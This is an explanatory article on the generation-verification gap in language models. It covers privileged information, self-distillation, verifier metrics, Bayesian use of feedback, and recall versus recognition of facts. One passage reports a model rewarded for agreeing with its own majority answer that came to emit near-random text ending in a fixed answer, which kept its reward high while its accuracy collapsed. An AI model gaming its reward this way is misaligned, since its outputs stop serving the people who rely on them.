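# Why a language model may judge or repair an answer better than it writes one: extra information and the generation-verification gap

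## What does it mean for a model to judge or repair better than it generates?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Developers use these models to write answers and also to grade, criticise and correct answers, including the models' own. Many methods for training and supervising these models assume that a model is better at grading and correcting an answer than at writing it, especially when it has information it lacked while writing.

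Programming gives the clearest example. A model writes a program for a contest problem, the program crashes, and the test environment returns a short message reporting a division by zero in line 73 and the input that caused it. Someone adds the message to the prompt, and the same model, without any retraining, fixes the line on its next try. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use this kind of message as their example of feedback in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, and observe that a model with such a message in its prompt can often spot a plausible mistake and propose a correction.

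A few added lines can matter because a language model chooses each token (a word or fragment of a word) based on all the text so far, including the prompt. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. (The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the family of openly available models used in most experiments on this subject, which have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.) Training fixes the weights, the numbers inside the model that turn text into probabilities. So p(next token | task) and p(next token | task, error message) are two different distributions from the same weights, and the model may fail under one and succeed under the other.

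Extra information can measurably improve a model's answers. From the task alone, the unmodified Qwen3-8B that Hübotter and colleagues started from solved 27.9% of 131 contest problems. In a separate test of the same model, accuracy was 32.5% when the prompt included the output of its earlier program, and 42.4% when it included a correct program from another of the model's own attempts, if one was available. Some of that last gain must be copying. More text did not always help. Adding the failed attempt to a prompt that already held the output and a correct program lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 39.3%, and the model's new program produced the same output as the failed one about three times as often.

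Researchers say a model has a latent capability when it shows an ability under some prompts but not reliably when given only the task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a model fresh from pretraining and a fully fine-tuned one. Such a small change could hardly have taught the skill from scratch. *Bits That Count* also distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching it, and finds that a few bits of information in a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability was already there. But success after a hint is weaker evidence of a latent capability when the hint gives away more of the answer. A model that solves an equation after a hint to substitute one variable plausibly had the ability all along, whereas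 one that gives 14 after reading "the answer is 14" may only be repeating what it read.

### What a model may be told

Privileged information is anything relevant to a task that a model gets when it judges, repairs or teaches, but not when it first answers. The informed model is the model with that information in its prompt, and the uninformed model is the same model without it. Papers on training call them the teacher and the student. An attempt is one response sampled from the uninformed model.

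The kinds of privileged information differ greatly in how much they reveal. A reference solution, which is a worked solution known to be correct, reveals the most. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The informed model's prompt also includes the full working, which ends in 14, and an instruction to then solve the problem using its own approach. A reference answer would be the 14 alone. Textual feedback is a comment on an attempt from a person, a model or a program. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Tool output is what a program returns about an attempt, such as an error message, a failed test or a proof checker's verdict. The division-by-zero message is an example, and it locates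 a fault without describing a correct program.

The extra information can also be another successful attempt, from the same model or a stronger one. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected a strong model's successful runs on customer-service and travel-planning tasks and made three kinds of information from them. The first kept every tool call with its arguments, the second kept only the tool names, and the third was a hint that the weaker model wrote for itself after reading the run. They also found that models below the frontier often struggle to use such information in a prompt until they are trained to do so.

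The remaining kind of privileged information is later outcomes, which come from the older literature where the term arose. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) notes that human teachers give explanations, comments and comparisons along with their examples, whereas learning programs got only the examples. It proposes supplying such extras during training, even though the program must do without them afterwards. Each training pair (x, y) of an input and its label becomes a triplet (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the privileged information, but the learned rule still takes only x. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting the result of an operation from what doctors know beforehand. Records of past patients also contain the complications that followed, and a program can train on these although no new patient's file will have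 them. Privileged information need not be technical. In one experiment summarised in *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), it consisted of an expert's poetic descriptions of handwritten fives and eights, turned into scores for traits such as stability and aggressiveness.

Vapnik and Izmailov wanted a learner to need fewer examples. In standard learning theory, the error beyond the best achievable shrinks roughly as 1/√ℓ with the number ℓ of examples when no available rule fits the training data perfectly, and as 1/ℓ when one does. They illustrate the difference with a problem that takes 100,000 examples at the slower rate and 320 at the faster one. An ideal teacher could move the learner to the faster rate by telling it how badly the best rule fits each example. Vapnik and Izmailov concede that real teachers do not know this, so the practical gain depends on how well the teacher chooses the explanations.

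*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combines this idea with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the probabilities that another assigns. The teacher model learns to classify from x\* and assigns a probability to each label. The student model then learns from x to match both those probabilities and the true labels. In the paper's medical example, the teacher would use the oncologist's report, while the student would have only the biopsy image.

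That scheme requires a teacher trained on the privileged information. A language model can take any text in its prompt, including that information, so the same weights can serve as both teacher and student. In early 2026 several groups built training methods on this, called self-distillation, in which the uninformed model learns to match the predictions of its informed copy. Zhao and colleagues and Hübotter and colleagues introduced such methods, as did *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which gives the informed copy an expert's demonstration. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review that counts more than two hundred works in the field by August of that year, describes the teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

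Using an informed copy of the model was attractive partly because the usual method, reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, has a weakness. In that method, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable relative to the failures. Each attempt gets a single mark for hundreds or thousands of tokens, and when every attempt fails, the marks are all equal and the model learns nothing. An informed copy can comment on every token, but its comments aren't necessarily good. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reran two of the founding methods and found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems.

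### Four abilities behind one word

"Judging" can refer to at least four tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at the next.

| Ability | What the model must do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Solving with help | Answer the task with privileged information in the prompt | The answer is correct |
| Error recognition | State whether, or where, an attempt goes wrong | The verdict is right, on good and bad attempts alike |
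| Repair | Turn a faulty attempt into a correct one | The new version is correct |
| Choosing | Pick the best of several attempts | The chosen attempt is correct |

Language models' ability to repair errors is only loosely linked to their ability to recognize them, although a person usually finds a fault before fixing it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) collected the wrong solutions that three models gave to 500 of the harder problems in a set of grade-school word problems. Li then asked each model in one prompt whether its solution was correct, and in another to check and correct it. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its wrong solutions and corrected 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

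Li tested old models on easy mathematics. The study also measured error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. This could have inflated GPT-3.5's score, but it cannot explain how Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it flagged. The most likely explanation, which Li also suggests, is that Haiku sometimes solved the problem again and got it right without identifying the original error.

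A model given privileged information, such as a reference solution in its prompt, can drop a faulty line of reasoning and follow the solution instead, which looks like a repair. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, therefore tested solving problems, recovering from errors and recognising errors separately. Their informed models solved hard problems and recovered from errors far more often than the uninformed ones, but did not reliably recognise the errors. If an experiment reports only corrected answers, readers can't tell which of these abilities it measured.

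A model can pick the best of several attempts without knowing whether any of them is right, because it only needs to rank them. But no ranking helps when every attempt is wrong. Two common measures show how much choosing well can improve accuracy: avg@k is the average accuracy over k attempts, and pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt among k. Picking at random achieves avg@k on average, while a perfect chooser achieves pass@k. For example, if one of four attempts at a problem is correct, avg@4 is 25%, but pass@4 counts the problem as solved.

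Researchers often draw more than k attempts and use all of them to calculate pass@k. With the same four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%. Squaring the 75% failure rate and subtracting the result from one would instead give about 44%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that calculating pass@k from the failure rate in this way consistently underestimates it, and presents the counting method as an unbiased alternative.

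Averaging over attempts also reduces the noise in scores on small benchmarks. A benchmark built on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only thirty questions, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. Robert and Qader note that two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as fifteen points. A small gain from a single run is therefore weak evidence of improvement, whether or not the model had extra information.

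### Two claims that often travel together

The assumption that models judge answers better than they write them contains two separate claims. The first is that checking an answer is easier than producing one from the same information, and the second is that a model performs better when it has more information.

Checking an answer can take less work than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The proposed factors give the checker no outside information, because 8,051 already determines them. Extra information can also make an answer easier to judge. In Vapnik and Izmailov's exchange-rate example, anyone who has tomorrow's rate can say today whether the currency will rise. Without that rate, assessing someone else's forecast may be just as hard as making one, so the advantage comes from the information rather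 than from checking being easy.

The generation-verification gap is easily confused with the benefit of extra information. Zhao and colleagues, for example, cite earlier work for the view that evaluation is often easier than generation, then hypothesise that explaining a given correct answer is "similarly easier than generation". But a model that evaluates an attempt without extra information has only the task and the attempt, whereas a model that explains a correct answer has been told the answer. Finding that a model explains correct answers easily would therefore be little evidence of whether it could have caught a mistake unaided.

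The two claims need different tests. To test whether a model checks better than it writes, researchers must give the judge only what the writer had, plus the attempt. They can test the effect of extra information by keeping the task the same and comparing results with and without that information. If the information includes the answer, the model will usually give that answer, which is unsurprising. It is unclear whether the information also improves abilities that copying can't supply, especially recognizing errors.

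Differences in computation can confound either comparison. Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes a long reasoning trace before its answer. Qwen3 can answer with or without this mode using the same weights. The trace adds no outside information, but it gives the model far more steps in which to work. If only the informed model runs in thinking mode, a difference in scores could come from the extra information or the extra computation. For this reason, Qiu and Agarwal set the mode separately for teacher and student.

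Which claim is true affects how much money and effort it takes to improve a model's output. If checking an answer is easier than writing one with the same information, a model can improve its output without outside help by making many attempts and keeping the ones it rates best. If only added information raises ability, somebody has to supply a test suite, a worked solution or an informed comment for every improvement, and improvement stops on tasks where nobody can.

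## How is the gap between generating and verifying measured?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's attempts after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them to favor those it rates highest, minus the accuracy of the original attempts. The verifier can be another model, or the same model prompted to grade answers instead of writing them.

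The definition starts from the true quality of a response y to a prompt x, written u(x, y) and called its utility. For a mathematics problem, u is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected utility J(f) of a model f is the average of u over the task's prompts and over the responses that f might give. For mathematics, that is simply the accuracy of a single attempt. The verifier g has no access to u, so it gives each response a score û of its own, such as a grade from 1 to 10. A weight function w converts the score into a weight of zero or more. Multiplying the probability of each response by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one, produces the reweighted model f[w(û)]. Then

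gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

The simplest weighting gives 1 to attempts that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest, which discards them. Song and colleagues illustrate this with five attempts at a question about babysitting pay, three of them right. The verifier accepts two of the right attempts and a wrong one that adds a $2 bonus not in the question. Accuracy rises from 60% for all five attempts to 66.7% for the three accepted, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

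A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point this way, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle ones. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = average over prompts of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Both numbers depend on which model verifies and how it grades. When Song and colleagues changed the grading method, one small model's gap on grade-school word problems ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points. Both numbers also require a trustworthy u. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that people can recognise fine prose they could never write, but that such judgements are hard to measure objectively. Nearly all the measurements therefore come from tasks with checkable answers.

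### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct attempts and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of all attempts are correct and accepted, and 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% are wrong and accepted, so 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 64% of the accepted attempts are correct. The gap is 64 − 40 = 24 points, and the relative gap is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40.

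If the model is correct 90% of the time and the verifier accepts the same shares as before, the accepted attempts are 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.03) = 96% correct. The gap shrinks to 6 points, while the relative gap grows to 0.60. Both numbers changed although the verifier did not, so neither measures the verifier alone. Let p be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and e the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The relative gap on this prompt is p(t − e) / (e + p(t − e)), which rises with p as long as t is greater than e and e is not zero. In practice, e probably rises too, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

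A verifier that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 80% of wrong ones has a gap of zero, however accurate the generator is. If 40% of all attempts are correct, then 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.48) = 40% of the accepted attempts are correct too, because the verifier has only discarded a fifth of the attempts at random.

### From a gap to a better model

Song and colleagues set out three conditions for self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own filtered attempts. The attempts must vary in quality. A model that always takes the most probable token gives the same response every time, which leaves nothing to choose between. The verification must be informative, which is what the gap measures. Finally, the trained model must reproduce the filtered attempts faithfully. If its accuracy ends up within ε of theirs, then

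J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

In the example with 40% accuracy, a training error of 4 points would still leave the new model at 60% or better.

The change in a model's accuracy after training is an unreliable measure of the gap, because training also changes things that have nothing to do with judging. In *Mind the Gap*, some fine-tuned models did better than the filtered attempts they had learned from because they had picked up the answer format that the grading program expected.

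### Labelling single attempts

Many papers report labelling accuracy instead. In *LUMOS* (2026), for example, a model judges whether a proposed answer is correct, and its accuracy is the share of judgements that match the truth. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one count equally. The table gives this accuracy for the verifiers from the worked example and for one that accepts every answer. The last column gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

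| Model's accuracy | Verifier accepts (correct / wrong) | Accuracy of accepted attempts | Gap | Relative gap | Labelling accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% / 30% | 64% | 24 points | 0.40 | 74% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% / 30% | 96% | 6 points | 0.60 | 79% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% / 80% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% / 80% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 74% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% / 100% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 50% |

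Labelling accuracy is misleading when nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the verifier that cannot tell right from wrong still labels 74% of attempts correctly, as many as the useful verifier does when the model is right 40% of the time. A verifier that accepts everything scores 90%, 11 points more than the useful verifier. If the model is right 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects everything scores 90%. The useful verifier scores only 71%, although filtering with it would raise the model's accuracy to 23%.

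Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. If 10% of the candidate answers are wrong, a verifier has to label more than 90% correctly to count as useful. That standard is sensible for a model that tells people whether something is true, since every wrong verdict misleads someone, but it is too strict for a filter. The useful verifier in the table falls 11 points short of the standard and still raises accuracy from 90% to 96%, because when it wrongly rejects a correct attempt, the model only has to try again.

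They also define a measure that subtracts a model's accuracy at generating answers from its accuracy at labelling its own attempts. For a single attempt, this measure has the same problem as labelling accuracy. A model that solved 10% of problems and rejected all its own attempts would label 90% of them correctly and score 90 − 10 = 80 points, even though it would keep no attempts.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on how many attempts are right, and Davidson and colleagues use it in their experiments. But it gives the rate of rejecting correct attempts the same weight as the rate of accepting wrong ones. A strict verifier that accepts half the correct attempts and no wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%, and so does a lenient one that accepts all the correct attempts and half the wrong ones. If the model writing the attempts is right 40% of the time, all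 the attempts the strict verifier accepts are correct, compared with 57% of those the lenient one accepts. Real verifiers differ in this way too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models trailed frontier models by at most about 10% in balanced accuracy, yet were substantially more likely to accept flawed proofs. The wording of the prompt also mattered, and one prompt biased the models towards rejecting correct proofs.

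### Choosing among several attempts

In practice a system often draws a fixed number of attempts and submits one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a selector that picks at random among the accepted attempts and fails if there are none. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. With k attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

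(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the accuracy of accepted attempts, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt is accepted. In the example with 40% accuracy, a is 0.32 and s is 0.50, so the result is 60% with four attempts and just under 64% with eight. More attempts can't raise it above 64%. Pass@k rises from 87% with four attempts to 98% with eight. The eight attempts almost always include a correct answer, but the verifier also accepts too many wrong ones.

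Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use "generation-verification gap" for a different quantity, pass@k minus the accuracy of the selected answers. With four attempts in the example, this is 87 − 60 = 27 points. A perfect verifier reduces this gap to zero but raises the gap defined by Song and colleagues to its maximum, so a smaller gap is better under this definition but worse under theirs.

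A third way to report selection is as the share of the distance from avg@k to pass@k that it recovers:

share recovered = (accuracy of selected answers − avg@k) / (pass@k − avg@k)

Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, applies this idea to models choosing among eight of their own attempts. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used it to measure how errors in a verifier affect selection. A model with one billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of 512 grade-school word problems. Single attempts were right 20.9% of the time, and at least one of the 32 attempts was right on 77.2% of the problems (pass@32). Hou then took a program that checks answers perfectly and flipped a fixed share of its verdicts at random. With 10% flipped, selection reached 53.1% accuracy, which is 57% of the distance from 20.9% to 77.2%. With 30% flipped, it reached 28.7%, or 14% of the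 distance, and with half flipped it did no better than chance.

The checker with 30% of its verdicts flipped has a labelling accuracy of about 70%. A verifier that rejected every attempt would have scored 79%, because 79% of the attempts were wrong.

The same faulty checker did less harm as a source of rewards in reinforcement learning. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement achieved with a perfect checker. Flipping a share r of verdicts at random reduces the average difference in reward between right and wrong attempts from 1 to 1 − 2r, or 0.8 here, so right attempts still receive more reward on average. Training also combines many verdicts, whereas selection relies on a single attempt. A measure based on selection may therefore understate how useful a verifier is in training. Mistakes that aren't random can do more harm. When Hou rewarded only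 the correct answer format, training kept just 16% and 30% of the improvement.

### Majority vote

A majority vote needs no verifier. The system draws several attempts and submits the most common final answer, and the measure is how much this improves on a single attempt. In Hou's experiment, the vote reached 45.5%, which is 44% of the way to pass@32 and far better than the checker did with 30% of its verdicts flipped.

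The vote is also a higher baseline than avg@k, at 45.5% compared with 20.9%. The checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped recovers about 24% of the remaining distance when measured from the vote, compared with 57% when measured from avg@k. The share is negative if selection does worse than the baseline, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports for some models that judged candidate answers alone.

Voting and judging can disagree on the same prompt. Suppose again that 40% of attempts are correct. If the wrong attempts scatter over many different answers, a large enough vote is almost always right, but if they all share one wrong answer, the vote is almost always wrong. In both cases, if a verifier accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, 64% of the attempts it accepts are correct. A verifier can add little when correct attempts are already in the majority. In *Inverse Reasoning Models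 for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), which looked at problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt, voting was right on more than 99% of those where correct attempts were in the majority.

Agreement among a model's answers can also stop being a sign that they are correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. After long training on one dataset, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Its reward was high because its attempts agreed, but its accuracy on other tests collapsed.

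### Averages over many problems

Calculations for one prompt do not apply directly to a benchmark, because problems differ in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a competition mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

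Differences in difficulty between problems can also make a verifier look better than it is. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solving model's accuracy. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, this equals the generation-verification gap on a single prompt, but the two can differ on a whole dataset. For example, a model might solve one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The verifier accepts 80% of attempts at the easy problem and 20% of attempts at the hard one, regardless of whether they are correct. Of the accepted attempts, 74% are correct, against an average accuracy of 50%. The verifier gain is therefore 24 points, even though the gap on each problem is zero, because the verifier accepts more attempts at the easy problem.

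Iyengar found a milder version of this in coding agents' attempts to fix real software bugs. The verifier gave higher scores to attempts at easier tasks. It scored a correct attempt above a wrong one 79% of the time when all tasks were pooled, but 75% of the time when both attempts were at the same task.

Despite this weakness, verifier gain is a better guide than labelling accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairings of solver and verifier, drawing up to ten solutions until the verifier accepted one. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. Among the models tested, better solvers also labelled solutions more accurately, but they gained no more than weaker solvers from judging their own solutions, partly because they were more likely to accept their own mistakes.

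### Accuracy with and without privileged information

Measuring the effect of extra information requires comparing accuracy with and without it, which none of the measures described so far does. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) also vary the amount of information in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They put part of a reference solution in the prompt, reworded so that it never states the final answer, and record accuracy as the share shown increases from none to all of it. One version shows only the beginning of the solution, and another hides randomly chosen words throughout.

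Accuracy rose smoothly as more of the solution was shown, but how it rose depended on the method. It climbed steadily as fewer words were hidden, whereas showing the beginning of the solution helped little until most of the solution was visible. The benefit of seeing half the solution therefore depends on which words are shown. Testing with partial solutions can also reveal differences that ordinary accuracy misses. In one series of models tested on grade-school word problems, accuracy without hints stayed near zero until the training computation reached 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%.

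This measure involves no verifier, so it can give a very different result from the generation-verification gap. A model might solve far more problems with half a solution in its prompt, yet accept its right and wrong attempts equally often when it judges them unaided. To test whether information improves judging, an experimenter can keep the attempts fixed, give the reference solution only to the verifier, and measure the gap again. Any increase in the gap is then due to the reference solution, although some of it may come from the verifier only comparing final answers.

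## Why might checking or correcting be easier than producing?

There are four main explanations. Some problems take far less work to check than to solve. A judge may have information that the writer lacked. A model may learn during training to recognise a right answer before it can recall one. And a model may rate good answers highly yet seldom produce them, because finding its own highest-rated answer takes a lot of searching. These explanations apply to different tasks. When neither the prompt nor the model's training determines the right answer, only new information can help.

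### Problems that are hard to solve and quick to check

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a short search. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking them still takes a split second. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives further examples. Substituting a proposed solution into a differential equation shows whether it works, even if the solver guessed it. Some methods of proving that a large number is prime also produce a certificate, a record that lets anyone confirm the result quickly. Some optimisation problems have certificates too, so a phone can confirm that a solution from a powerful computer is the best possible.

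NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, finding a solution to those problems is harder than checking one, no matter who or what attempts it.

Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when checking means redoing the work. Someone who wants to know whether 83 × 97 is 8,051 has to multiply again. A shortcut compares remainders after division by nine, but it would also accept the wrong answer 8,015.

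Accepting an answer can also take much more work than rejecting one. One failing input proves a program wrong, but proving it right means covering every possible input. A judge can reject a proof after finding one bad step, but must check every step before accepting it. Errors also accumulate across steps, so a judge that wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, independently each time, will reject about a third of valid forty-step proofs. Showing that a problem has no solution is difficult for a similar reason, unless the solver can supply a certificate.

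Even when a quick check exists, a language model may not carry it out. If a model must say in one word whether 83 × 97 = 8,051, it has to either do the multiplication while computing a single token or judge by whether the equation looks plausible.

Correcting an answer saves work only if most of the answer is sound. A model can keep most of a program that fails because of one line, but if the whole approach is wrong, it has to start again, and the old attempt may mislead it. That would explain why adding the failed program to the prompt lowered accuracy in the experiment by Hübotter and colleagues.

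### What feedback adds

Feedback can help even on tasks where checking is no easier than producing. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list but does not say in which order. Call the request x and the intended order y. The model gives ascending order a probability of 0.60, descending order 0.10, and all other orders, such as alphabetical, 0.30. The user wants descending order. The model writes an ascending program, which fails a test, and the feedback f shows that the correct output was [3, 2, 1]. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

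p(y | x, f) ∝ p(y | x) × p(f | x, y)

The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability of this feedback if y were the intended order. Multiplying the two factors for each y and dividing by the sum of these products, 0.086, gives the last column.

| Intended order | Probability before | Likelihood of the feedback | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 7% |
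| Another order | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 35% |
| Descending | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 58% |

The probability of descending order rises from 10% to about 58%. The likelihood for ascending order is slightly above zero because the test might be faulty, and the likelihood for descending order is below 1 because the test could have used a different list.

How much the feedback helps depends on its details. If the model learned only that its ascending program was wrong, it could rule out ascending order, but the other two possibilities would keep their ratio of three to one, so the probability of descending order would rise to only 25%.

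The starting probabilities also matter, because a vague hint helps mainly when the model already gave the right answer more than a tiny probability. If the model had given descending order only 0.1%, with the difference going to the other orders, the same test result would have raised it to about 1%. An explicit comment such as "sort from largest to smallest" could still make descending order likely. If the comment had a likelihood of 0.5 under descending order and one in 100,000 under any other, it would raise the probability from 0.1% to 98%.

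A language model's training doesn't guarantee that it follows Bayes' rule. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the model's probabilities with and without feedback both come from one joint distribution over responses and feedback. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule holds, so feedback makes a response more probable by exactly the factor by which the response makes the feedback more probable. In the sorting example, descending order becomes 5.8 times as probable, and 0.50 is 5.8 times 0.086. The logarithm of this factor is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback.

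Shen and colleagues tested one consequence of the assumption on Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions in materials science once without a hint and four more times, each time with a hint that a different option was correct. If the assumption holds, the probabilities a model gives the options without a hint must be a weighted average of the four sets it gives with hints. This was true to within 0.001 on all the questions for Qwen3 and on 80% for OLMo. But the models usually put nearly all the probability on whichever option the hint named, so almost any set of probabilities without a hint would pass the test. The result is therefore weak evidence that models combine ambiguous feedback correctly.

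To use feedback well, a model must also be able to predict when that feedback would occur. If it can't predict when a compiler reports a particular error, it can't use the error to infer which mistakes are more likely. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest improvements from training a model to match a copy of itself that has seen the feedback, and proposes also training the model to predict how the environment will respond to its actions.

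### How much a context reveals

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measure what an added context c reveals about the correct response y\* by their conditional mutual information:

I(y\*; c | x) = H(y\* | x) − H(y\* | x, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. In the sorting example, the model's initial uncertainty is 1.30 bits. Suppose a reliable test shows only whether an ascending program is right. By the model's estimate, the program has a 60% chance of passing, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 40% chance of failing, which would leave 0.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.32 bits, so the test provides about 0.97 bits of information.

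Mutual information is an average over all possible contexts, so it can be a poor guide to the value of one message. The [3, 2, 1] result reduces the uncertainty only from 1.30 to 1.25 bits, even though it makes the right order almost six times as probable, because one order replaces another as the model's most probable answer.

Kim and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 mathematics problems that it sometimes solved, varying how much of a solution they included in its context. Its accuracy was 30% with no added context, 78% with only the short write-up of a solution, and 98% with the full solution, which also included the long reasoning trace that led to the write-up. Its responses averaged about 13,000 tokens with no added context, 12,000 with the write-up and 1,900 with the full solution.

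The write-up presumably still stated the final answer, so the trace can have added little information about that answer, but it did save the model most of the working. A well-posed mathematics problem already determines its answer, so a reasoner with unlimited computation could be certain of the answer without seeing a solution. The model is uncertain only because it has not worked the problem out. The sorting request is different because no amount of reasoning can reveal an order that the user never stated.

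### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A model has to produce the name to answer "What is the capital of France?", but it only has to say yes or no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", which already includes the name. Psychologists make the same distinction between recall and recognition in human memory.

Davidson and colleagues use it to define a factual generation-verification gap. They distinguish this from the computational gap on problems such as factoring and the aesthetic gap in matters of taste such as good prose. They study facts because researchers can control which facts a model sees in training and can score the answers objectively. Reasoning ability, by contrast, seems to draw on many scattered training examples.

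A language model may learn to recognize right answers before it can produce them. Answering yes or no is a choice between two options, while writing a name may take several tokens, any of which can be wrong. Statistical learning theory also suggests that learning to separate right answers from wrong ones is generally easier than learning the full distribution of answers.

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on these sentences: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). The training text contained no questions. They then tested whether the models could state each fact, accept the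 true version and reject false ones.

The experiment had three phases:

- **Acquisition.** All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. At one stage verification could be well above chance while generation was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model never closed it. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, gave no sign of when the gap opened or closed.
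- **Continual learning.** The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Larger models kept more of it, as did models that had trained longer on the original facts.
- **Updating.** Starting again from models that knew the original facts, the researchers rewrote the sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models stated the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the new answer and the old one as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

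Nothing in the updated sentences marked the old answers as wrong, so the models had no direct signal to reject them. Their recognition may have reflected familiarity more than a judgement about which answer is currently correct. If so, recognition develops first in training but is also the harder ability to correct.

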